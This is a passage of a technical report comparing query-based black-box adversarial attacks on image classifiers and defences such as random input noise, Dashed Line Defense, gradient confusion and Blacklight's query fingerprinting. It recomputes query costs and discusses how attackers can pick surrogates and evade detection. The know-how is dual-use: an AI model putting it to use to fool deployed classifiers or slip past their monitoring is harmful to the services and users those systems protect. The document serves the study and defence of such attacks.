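The attack with the highest success rate keeps its ordinary average, which its failures do not affect. Every other attack's average also includes the full query limit once for each additional image it would have needed to fool to match that success rate.

### TREMBA and AutoZOOM under four rules

Huang and Zhang's formula can be reversed to recover the average over successes (all recalculations below are original). In the targeted attack on VGG19, AutoZOOM succeeded on 25.8% of images and TREMBA on 98.47%, with a limit of 50,000 queries. AutoZOOM's reported average was 40,195, so its average over successes was

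$$q = \frac{0.9847 \times 40{,}195 - (0.9847 - 0.258) \times 50{,}000}{0.258} \approx 12{,}600 .$$

About 92% of the reported figure is the charge for failures. The table shows how the comparison changes with the rule, assuming that failed attacks run to the limit:

| Treatment of failures | AutoZOOM | TREMBA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 12,600 | 853 | 15 |
| All charged at the limit, average over all images | 40,300 | 1,605 | 25 |
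| Charged only where the best attack does better | 40,195 | 853 | 47 |
| All queries divided by the number of successes | 156,400 | 1,630 | 96 |

TREMBA does best under every rule, but the size of its lead depends largely on which rule is used. The last row is the relevant one for an attacker who pays for every query and can use any image that works. Even that row depends on the query limit, since an attacker could give up on hard images much earlier than 50,000 queries. The factor of 15 makes AutoZOOM look better than it is, because AutoZOOM's average covers only about a quarter of the images, probably the easiest.

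The averaging rule matters less for attacks with high success rates. Against Trans-P-RGF, which starts from a transferred perturbation and follows the surrogates' gradient, TREMBA's lead on VGG19 falls from a factor of 2.7 to 2.4. On MobileNetV2, where Trans-P-RGF succeeded on 91.6% of images, the lead falls from 8.3 to 5.6. TREMBA's lead still grows when no surrogate has an architecture similar to the target's, but by less than in the published averages.

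A few failures can raise the average substantially when the query limit is far above the typical count. In the untargeted attack on VGG19, AutoZOOM succeeded on 94.2% of images, and its reported average of 5,184 queries falls to about 2,400 when only successful attacks are counted.

### Charging Meta Attack for its failures

The same formula makes Meta Attack look worse. In the targeted attack on a tiny-ImageNet VGG19, Meta Attack averaged 11,498 queries with a success rate of 54%, and AutoZOOM averaged 53,778 with 87%. If both averages cover successes only, Meta Attack's lead is a factor of 4.7. Charging its extra failures at 100,000 queries each gives

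$$\frac{0.33 \times 100{,}000 + 0.54 \times 11{,}498}{0.87} \approx 45{,}000 ,$$

which reduces the lead to a factor of 1.2. The lead disappears at a charge of about 123,000 queries per failure. On the ResNet-34 target, where AutoZOOM succeeded on 95% of images, it disappears at about 104,000.

Du and colleagues do not report a query limit for this test, so 100,000 is an assumption. It is not extreme, since two other attacks in the same comparison averaged 119,648 and 252,009 queries. But an attacker might notice that Meta Attack has stalled and stop it early, so its failures would use fewer queries.

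Dividing all queries by the number of successes changes the ranking. If each failure is counted as 100,000 queries, Meta Attack needs about 96,700 queries per success and AutoZOOM about 68,700. Meta Attack needs fewer queries per success than AutoZOOM only if each failure is counted as less than about 60,000.

Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids having to choose an average. Huang and Zhang include such plots because a few very hard images can dominate a mean. Du and colleagues' plots for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and tiny-ImageNet show Meta Attack ahead of ZOO and AutoZOOM at every query limit. These plots are better evidence for Meta Attack than its average query counts, but they do not cover the targeted attacks, many of which failed.

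### How often an attack checks for success

An attack's query count also depends on how often it checks for success. In AdvFlow's comparison, AdvFlow and NAttack checked only every 200 queries, so an image that either attack could have succeeded on after 30 queries counts as 200.

Bandits and SimBA had medians of 182 and 126 queries on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, so their counts were evidently not rounded the same way. If successes fall evenly within each block of 200 queries, the rounding adds about 100 queries to NAttack's average. NAttack and SimBA both averaged 238 queries on that classifier, so NAttack probably needed far fewer queries than SimBA.

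On the Free model, subtracting 100 would reduce AdvFlow's average from 422 queries to about 320, compared with SimBA's 463. AdvFlow would then use about 30% fewer queries than SimBA, instead of 9% fewer. The coarse checks therefore understate AdvFlow's advantage over SimBA on defended models. They also understate its disadvantage to NAttack on the undefended model, where subtracting 100 from both averages increases the gap from fourfold to sixfold.

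### What the attacker needs before the first query

A query count starts at zero when the attacker submits the first image to the target. By then, the attacker may have collected data, obtained surrogate classifiers and trained a network:

| Attack | Images for training | Known classifiers | What the trained network can be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA, targeted | 49,000 | 4 | One target class |
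| Meta Attack | 10,000, with a gradient from each classifier | 3 | Any target class |
| AdvFlow | Clean images without labels | None | Any classifier of similar images |
| Square Attack | None | None | No trained network |

The data requirement goes beyond the number of images, because surrogates for the target's classes need labelled photographs of those classes. Researchers who work on ImageNet can download suitable classifiers, as Huang and Zhang did, so their papers rarely report this requirement. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) warn in *SoK* that ready-made models may not exist in other fields, especially security-critical ones.

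Training costs matter less as the attacker reuses the network. If training costs $F$ and each attack costs $v$, the cost per image over $N$ images is

$$c(N) = \frac{F}{N} + v .$$

The 2026 tests of ASA reported training times and times per image for three learned attacks on the same type of graphics card, with at most 100 queries per image. Put into the formula, they give these minutes per image:

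| Images attacked | AdvFlow | CG-Attack | MCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 270 | 1,158 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 38 | 132 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 15 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 12 | 19 |

Training adds little computation per image when spread over a few hundred images, but CG-Attack and MCG still need many minutes of computation for each image. Their query counts leave out both the training and this per-image computation.

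Whether training a generator saves money also depends on which attack it replaces. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that Ilyas and colleagues quoted, TREMBA saves about $24 per successful targeted attack on VGG19 compared with NES, but only about $2.90 compared with Trans-P-RGF. If training cost $100 (a made-up figure), the attacker would recover it after five images if the alternative were NES and after 35 if it were Trans-P-RGF. For untargeted attacks on VGG19, TREMBA saves only 42 queries over Trans-P-RGF, or about ten cents, so the attacker would need roughly a thousand images to recover the same $100.

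The targeted query counts are for an attacker who wants the same wrong label for every image. If each image had a different target class, the number of queries per image would never fall.

Training can also use queries to other models. The version of Meta Attack that learns from estimated gradients used about 63 million. On MNIST, the trained network saved about 590 queries per untargeted attack compared with an untrained one, so it would take more than 100,000 such attacks to save as many queries as the training used.

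### Tables of authors' own figures

*Back in Black*, which is often used to compare black-box attacks, collects the success rates and query counts that the original papers reported. Mahmood and Rathbun did not run the attacks themselves. They contributed a way to decide which of these numbers are comparable.

Each definition of success can be described by three yes-or-no conditions: the classifier must give a wrong label, the attack must stay within a fixed number of queries, and the perturbation must stay within a budget. For example, in untargeted attacks on Inception v3, ZO-ADMM has a success rate of 100% and Square Attack has 92.2%, but only Square Attack had to keep its perturbation below a set Euclidean length, so the higher rate does not show that ZO-ADMM is the stronger attack. Meta Attack's success rates are likewise not comparable with TREMBA's, because Meta Attack had no perturbation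 budget.

The conditions leave out some important differences. Mahmood and Rathbun classify both TREMBA and Square Attack as having no fixed query budget, although the original experiments stopped at 50,000 and 10,000 queries respectively. The scheme also does not record what the attacker knew beforehand. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 0.05, the survey lists these averages:

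| Attack | Target model | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | ResNet-34 | 100% | 27 |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 |
| P-RGF | ResNet-34 | 100% | 328 |
| P-RGF | ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 388 |

Mahmood and Rathbun point out that the classifiers differ slightly. A more important difference is that TREMBA had surrogate models, unlike Square Attack. The ranking also depends on which experiment's query counts are used, since Feng and colleagues' higher counts for TREMBA would put it behind Square Attack.

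### How much the attacker is assumed to know

Suya and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge instead of by method. They collected 164 attacks on image classifiers, 102 of them from major security and machine-learning conferences. For each attack, they recorded whether the attacker can query the target before the final submission, what the target returns, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

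Almost all attacks with trained generators assume that the attacker's data come from the same distribution as the target's. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data that overlap only partly, or not at all, with the target's. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can collect many roughly similar images, while the target's training data are usually private.

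The low query counts of learned attacks therefore come mostly from tests under conditions that favour them. Some papers also test less favourable conditions, as Feng and colleagues did with split training sets, but only as additional tests of attacks developed with matching data. Query counts usually rose in these additional tests.

Suya and colleagues also criticise papers that give a new attack more information than its rivals. In one case, they report that adding surrogate models to a weaker query-based attack overturned the original paper's claim. The same objection applies to the comparison of MCG with Square Attack alone.

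Most of the attacks also assume that the target returns a score for every class. Commercial services often return only the highest scores, and Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for that setting, a version of NES by Ilyas and colleagues. They adapted Square Attack to targets that return only the top label and its confidence, and ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. The adapted attack clearly outperformed the NES version but did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. An attack with more information should be able to do at least as well, so the adapted attack evidently doesn't make full use of the confidence score. Learned attacks that use the margin loss would need a similar adaptation, because they also need the runner-up's score.

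The survey recommends comparing transfer attacks by running time as well. Papers usually give each attack the same number of steps on the surrogate, but a faster attack can take more steps in the same time and may then succeed more often. The same comparison would be useful for attacks with learned priors, some of which need minutes of computation per image.

### BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues ran the attacks themselves in a shared codebase. The query-based part of their benchmark has 29 attacks and 1,618 evaluations, each pairing an attack and its settings with one target model. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. The targets were six CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, five of them adversarially trained. Each attack ran with and without a target class, under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits. The results include the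 success rate and the mean and median query counts.

The best score-based attacks all used surrogates. Zheng and colleagues rank MCG, which has a learned generator, first for both targeted and untargeted attacks. They describe P-RGF, which trains nothing, as remarkably comparable. Among attacks without surrogates, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. (The overview gives these results as charts for one ImageNet target, ResNet-50, with full tables on the project's website.)

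This ranking supports using surrogates much more than it supports using generators. If most of MCG's advantage came from its generator, P-RGF should have been far behind. The best decision-based attack, CISA, also uses gradient information from a surrogate. Zheng and colleagues name five surrogate-assisted score-based attacks (MCG, P-RGF, CG-Attack, BASES and Subspace Attack). They do not list TREMBA or GFCS, so the benchmark does not show how those two compare.

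The benchmark is independent of most of the attacks it covers, but its corresponding author, Baoyuan Wu, also co-wrote the papers on CG-Attack and MCG. This does not make the ranking wrong, but developers usually know best how to tune their own attack. P-RGF's strong result does not raise the same concern. Zheng and colleagues date the improvement in score-based attacks to 2022, when surrogate-assisted methods emerged in their timeline, but Cheng and colleagues had described P-RGF in 2019.

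Surrogates helped most when the perturbation had to be small. CG-Attack, BASES, P-RGF and MCG kept high success rates with very small perturbation budgets. Tests at small budgets therefore reveal more about what an attacker gains from a prior than tests at 0.05, where Square Attack's random stripes are sometimes enough to succeed.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether 1,000 images are enough. They drew five different sets from the ImageNet validation images, again with one image per class, and the averages and the ranking of the attacks hardly changed. But results for single images varied widely, so the tests on 10 or 50 images in some of the original papers are much less reliable.

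### Newer targets

The benchmark included the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both mostly absent from the original papers on learned attacks. Most attacks did worse against these two than against ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which agrees with the results for CG-Attack and MCG in the 2026 tests of ASA. Low query counts on older networks therefore don't reliably predict low counts on current ones.

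Zheng and colleagues measure difficulty by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. This ratio penalises failures, but too lightly to reflect the total queries used per success. An attack that succeeds half the time and averages 1,000 queries when it succeeds has a ratio of 2,000. If each failure uses 10,000 queries, the attacker actually uses 11,000 per success.

They also tested which surrogates suit which targets by running transfer attacks between 12 ImageNet models from four families: ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin (another vision transformer). Perturbations transferred fairly well within each family. Between families, network type did not reliably predict transfer, which was high between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. An attacker who wants to fool a transformer may therefore do well with a modern convolutional surrogate.

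Zheng and colleagues propose a different measure, adversarial divergence. They model the distribution of successful perturbations for each classifier, as CG-Attack does, and calculate how far apart two such distributions are. Pairs of classifiers with low divergence had high transfer rates. This is largely expected by definition, because perturbations that succeed against both classifiers transfer between them. The measure would help an attacker choose surrogates only if the target's distribution could be estimated with few queries, but estimating it requires successful perturbations against the target, which take queries to find.

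## Defences that blur the scores or watch the queries

The query counts compared so far come from target models that return exact scores and treat every query separately. A service can instead alter the scores to mislead an attacker's search. It can also store submitted images and look for the near-duplicates that a search produces. Both defences disrupt the search, so they do little against an attack whose first query succeeds. The main papers on these defences report no tests against attacks that use trained generators, so their effect on such attacks is mostly inferred.

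### How noise in the scores spoils a gradient estimate

Suppose that the service adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to every loss value the attacker sees. The attacker estimates the gradient in a search space of $k$ dimensions from $b$ samples, each costing one query:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{b\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \big[ L(z + \sigma u_i) + s\,\xi_i \big]\, u_i ,$$

where $\xi_i$ is standard normal noise. The defence contributes the term $\frac{s}{b\sigma} \sum \xi_i u_i$. The products $\xi_i u_i$ are independent and average zero, and each has an expected squared length of $k$. The squared length of their sum is therefore $bk$ on average, and the noise adds a squared error of

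$$\Big(\frac{s}{b\sigma}\Big)^2 bk = \frac{k\,s^2}{b\,\sigma^2} .$$

Antithetic pairs give the same error for the same number of queries.

With equal $s$, $b$ and $\sigma$, a search over TREMBA's 1,568-number code has 1/96 of the added error of a search over 150,528 colour values. But as before, the smaller space helps only if it contains more than its proportional share, about 1% here, of the gradient's squared length. The attacker can also reduce the added error by sampling more widely. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts it to a quarter, as long as the loss stays roughly linear over that distance.

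### Random noise defence

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), the service adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\nu$ to each submitted image, instead of to the score, and returns the scores for the noisy copy. To first order, this gives the loss a random error with standard deviation $s = \nu \|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. For a pixel search with few samples, the formula above implies that the attacker needs about $1 + \nu^2/\sigma^2$ times as many queries (this report's own calculation). With $\nu = 0.02$, the factor is 401 for $\sigma = 0.001$ but only 1.04 for $\sigma = 0.1$. The paper's theorems also depend on $\nu/\sigma$.

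They ran seven attacks, none of which uses a surrogate, with up to 10,000 queries per image. To make the test harder, they tuned the attacks' step sizes and let them average up to ten answers for the same image. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The noise was 0.02 on the ordinary model and 0.05 on the adversarially trained one:

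| | Undefended | Noise | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0.0 | 24.5 | 72.4 | 86.4 |
| Bandits | 2.0 | 53.6 | 41.6 | 81.0 |
| SignHunter | 3.0 | 31.4 | 28.9 | 63.2 |
| Square Attack | 0.0 | 10.1 | 15.9 | 38.6 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 74.9 | 73.0 | 61.6 | 58.2 |

Noise alone stopped about half of the Bandits attacks but only a tenth of the Square Attacks, whose large steps change the loss by more than the noise does. Qin and colleagues say that combining noise with adversarial training maintains accuracy, although the noise lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points.

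Averaging the answers to repeated queries helped some attacks but not others. With a total of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers per image cut Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%, but NES's failure rate rose from 76.2% to 78.1%.

The formula explains the difference. Averaging $M$ answers divides $s^2$ by $M$, but it also leaves NES with $1/M$ as many samples, so the added error stays the same and the ordinary sampling error grows. Square Attack only compares one image with another, so more reliable answers help it directly.

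Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed nearly the same defence. They tested it against eight attacks and report that a small amount of noise neutralises most query-based attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues consider this too optimistic. In their CIFAR-10 tests, NES almost never failed once its samples were spread as widely as the defender's noise, which was set to 0.01.

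### Dashed Line Defense

Input noise can change the predicted label, which reduces accuracy. A defence that changes only the scores avoids this. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) first shows a weakness in AAA, a 2022 defence of this type that makes the loss seem to rise over stretches where it really falls. These stretches are smooth, so an attacker can make progress by switching between minimising and maximising the loss whenever the search stalls.

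Their own defence, DLD, breaks the stretches into narrow strips. Let $L$ be the true margin between the top two scores, $B$ the largest multiple of $\tau$ that does not exceed $L$, and $r = L - B$. The service returns the margin

$$L' = \begin{cases} B + h\tau + (1-h)\,r & \text{in every other strip,} \\ B + h\tau - h\,r & \text{in the strips between.} \end{cases}$$

In the experiments, $\tau = 6$, $h = 0.3$ and each strip is 0.12 wide. Suppose an attack lowers the true margin from 2.94 to 2.82. The returned margin drops from 3.86 to 0.95, so the attack appears to have made great progress. For true margins of 2.70 and 2.58, however, the defence returns 3.69 and 1.03. An ordinary search rejects both improvements because both returned margins exceed 0.95, and it will reject every later improvement too, unless a single step carries the true margin below zero.

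Fu and colleagues tested the defence with Square Attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with a budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They tried the ordinary search and three modified versions. The table gives the accuracy left by whichever version did most damage:

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Random noise of 0.02 | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
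| AAA, wave-shaped version | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| DLD | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

DLD did best on all three models. The most damaging version of the attack against it used simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a dead end. That version is weak even without a defence. It left the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, nearly as much as with DLD, so a better-designed attack might do considerably more damage.

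Fu and colleagues also prove that if no single step changes the margin by much, an ordinary search is very unlikely to succeed even with unlimited queries. In the experiment, the ordinary Square Attack still succeeded on 28% of images against the defended WideResNet-50, perhaps because its first steps are large.

DLD never changes the predicted label, so accuracy is unchanged. But it makes the scores less useful, because the margin can move by up to 6. If the scores are logits, as a shift that large implies, the odds between the top two classes can change by a factor of up to about 400.

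### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, choose the altered scores with the help of the model's own gradients. For each query, their defence, GCD, looks for a probability vector whose margin $\tilde f$ would lead the attacker away from the true gradient of the margin $f$:

$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \big\langle \nabla_x f,\; \nabla_x \tilde f \big\rangle \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\tilde y - \hat y\|_1 \le 0.5 ,$$

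where $\hat y$ holds the true probabilities and $\tilde y$ the returned ones. The exact problem is circular, since the gradient of $\tilde f$ depends on the answer, so the defence solves an approximation. It computes how each logit responds to the pixels, works out the most misleading direction in the space of logits, and runs a numerical optimiser to find probabilities that match it. A final correction keeps the top label. On ImageNet, the optimiser adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities. The same image always gets the same answer, so averaging repeated queries reveals nothing new.

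On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with at most 1,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05, GCD cut the success rate of Square Attack from 99.4% to 30.7%, SignHunter from 99.0% to 14.5%, and Bandits from 98.0% to 28.1%. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, AAA was more effective than GCD against Square Attack, which succeeded on 26.7% of images against AAA and 33.8% against GCD. GCD was more effective against the better of two adaptive versions of Square Attack, which succeeded on 30.1% of images against GCD and 40.5% against AAA.

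The measured angles do not fully explain these results. Over 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 images, the gradient implied by the returned scores was about 25 to 28 degrees away from the undefended gradient on average. A step in that direction still reduces the loss by roughly 90% of the maximum possible, and black-box attacks routinely succeed with far worse gradient estimates. Sudden jumps in the scores between neighbouring images may matter more than the angle. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their trajectory evidence does not establish causality.

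GCD does not reduce accuracy and adds about 15% to the computing time per query, but it distorts the probabilities more than any other defence in the comparison. The returned vector differed from the true one by 0.58 on average, so about 29 percentage points of probability had moved to other classes. Random noise of 0.01 gave an average difference of 0.11. GCD's average difference exceeds the limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the probabilities after the optimisation.

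### Blacklight's record of fingerprints

A search for a small perturbation has to submit many versions of the same photograph. Ordinary users rarely do this, so a service can look for it. Comparing whole images is too slow, however. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, report that comparing one ImageNet picture with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes. Their system stores a short fingerprint of each image instead:

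1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
2. Write the image as one long row of values and slide a window along it. For CIFAR-10, a window of 20 values gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
3. Turn each segment into a number with a one-way hash function and a secret value known only to the service.
4. Keep the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of entries with any earlier one.

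A changed value affects only the segments that contain it. If 1% of the values, scattered at random, change after rounding, about 82% of the segments stay the same, and the two fingerprints share roughly 40 of their 50 entries. The fingerprints of two unrelated photographs share almost none. An attacker who doesn't know the secret value cannot predict which segments will enter the fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks, including two versions of NES, on four image-classification tasks. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, typically after two to six queries. The Boundary Attack, which starts from a different image, took more queries to detect, but fewer than 40 on average. In the other attacks, Blacklight also flagged more than 90% of queries. This share matters because an attacker can return after a ban. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack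 succeeded. An earlier record-keeping defence caught less than 2% of the queries, and 78% to 100% of persistent attacks succeeded against it.

Consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet photographs, but this may overstate how much they differ from ordinary traffic, since real users may submit successive video frames or the same picture twice. The defence's success also depends on what attackers know about it, and adaptive attackers have since weakened some defences that keep records of past queries.

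### Compression, detectors and human viewers

Outside the laboratory, an adversarial example may also have to survive image compression and escape notice. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested these conditions on a ResNet152V2 that they ran themselves, with pictures of cats that the attacks had to turn into dogs. They compared SimBA, its low-frequency version SimBA-DCT and Square Attack with their own attack, ECLIPSE, which blurs its gradient estimates and uses a surrogate to choose the parts of the picture to query:

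| Attack | Survived JPEG compression | Detector's AUROC | People who saw little or no alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 50% | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 63% | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 73% | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 96% | 8.9% |

An example counts as surviving if compression lowers the target class's confidence by less than 0.05. The detector checks individual images for unusual frequencies. The last column comes from a survey of 127 people. Square Attack, among the most query-efficient attacks without a surrogate, was the easiest to detect for both the detector and the people surveyed.

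According to the paper's conclusion, ECLIPSE's attacks still succeed after compression in 89% of cases, but that figure counts every example whose confidence fell by less than 0.3. Since the attack stops soon after the confidence passes 0.5, some of those examples may no longer fool the classifier.

ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries. Guidance from the surrogate reduced the number of queries by 18%, but the attack still sends thousands of similar images, which systems like Blacklight are designed to detect. Panebianco and colleagues did not test their attacks against such a system.

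### What remains for a learned prior

Qin and colleagues' tests of random noise do not include an attack with a trained generator, and neither do the tests of Blacklight, DLD and GCD. Qin and colleagues exclude attacks that rely on surrogates because a real attacker can rarely obtain the target's training data. Fu and colleagues use only Square Attack, which they say is the strongest score-based attack according to BlackboxBench, but that benchmark's overview ranks MCG higher.

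In the closest test, which is older, a learned starting point raised NAttack's success rate against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. So a good starting point can help against randomness in the model's outputs, though this defence differs from the ones above.

An attack that succeeds on its first query is hard for any of these defences to stop. DLD and GCD always return the model's true label, and Blacklight has no earlier version of the image to compare it with. CG-Attack's many first-query successes on undefended CIFAR-10 models would therefore remain. Javeri and colleagues' results show a similar pattern for Square Attack, which has no learned prior. Its successes against GCD on CIFAR-10 took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended model, so most of the attacks that still worked did so almost at once. Random noise could undo a first perturbation that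 only just crosses the decision boundary, but TREMBA trains its generator to cross the boundary by a wide margin on its surrogate models.

A learned attack that has to search loses most of this protection. TREMBA's targeted attacks need around a thousand queries, nearly all altered copies of the same photograph. NES also submits batches of altered copies, and Blacklight detected it after two or three queries in the reported tests. Li and colleagues also simulated attacks in which the attacker received the exact gradient at every query, which is better information than any learned predictor supplies. Blacklight still caught 81% of the attacks modelled on PGD and all of those modelled on Carlini and Wagner's attack.

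Altered scores could especially harm attacks that train on the target's answers. The Simulator learns to reproduce those scores, so it would also learn the distortion and repeat it when it answers queries in the target's place. A generator with fixed weights avoids that problem, but the attack still uses the returned margin to guide its search.

Adversarial training is the obvious addition to these defences because it makes the first query much less likely to succeed. The attacker then has to search, and these defences disrupt that search. Even so, most Square Attacks succeeded against adversarial training combined with random noise in Qin and colleagues' ImageNet test.
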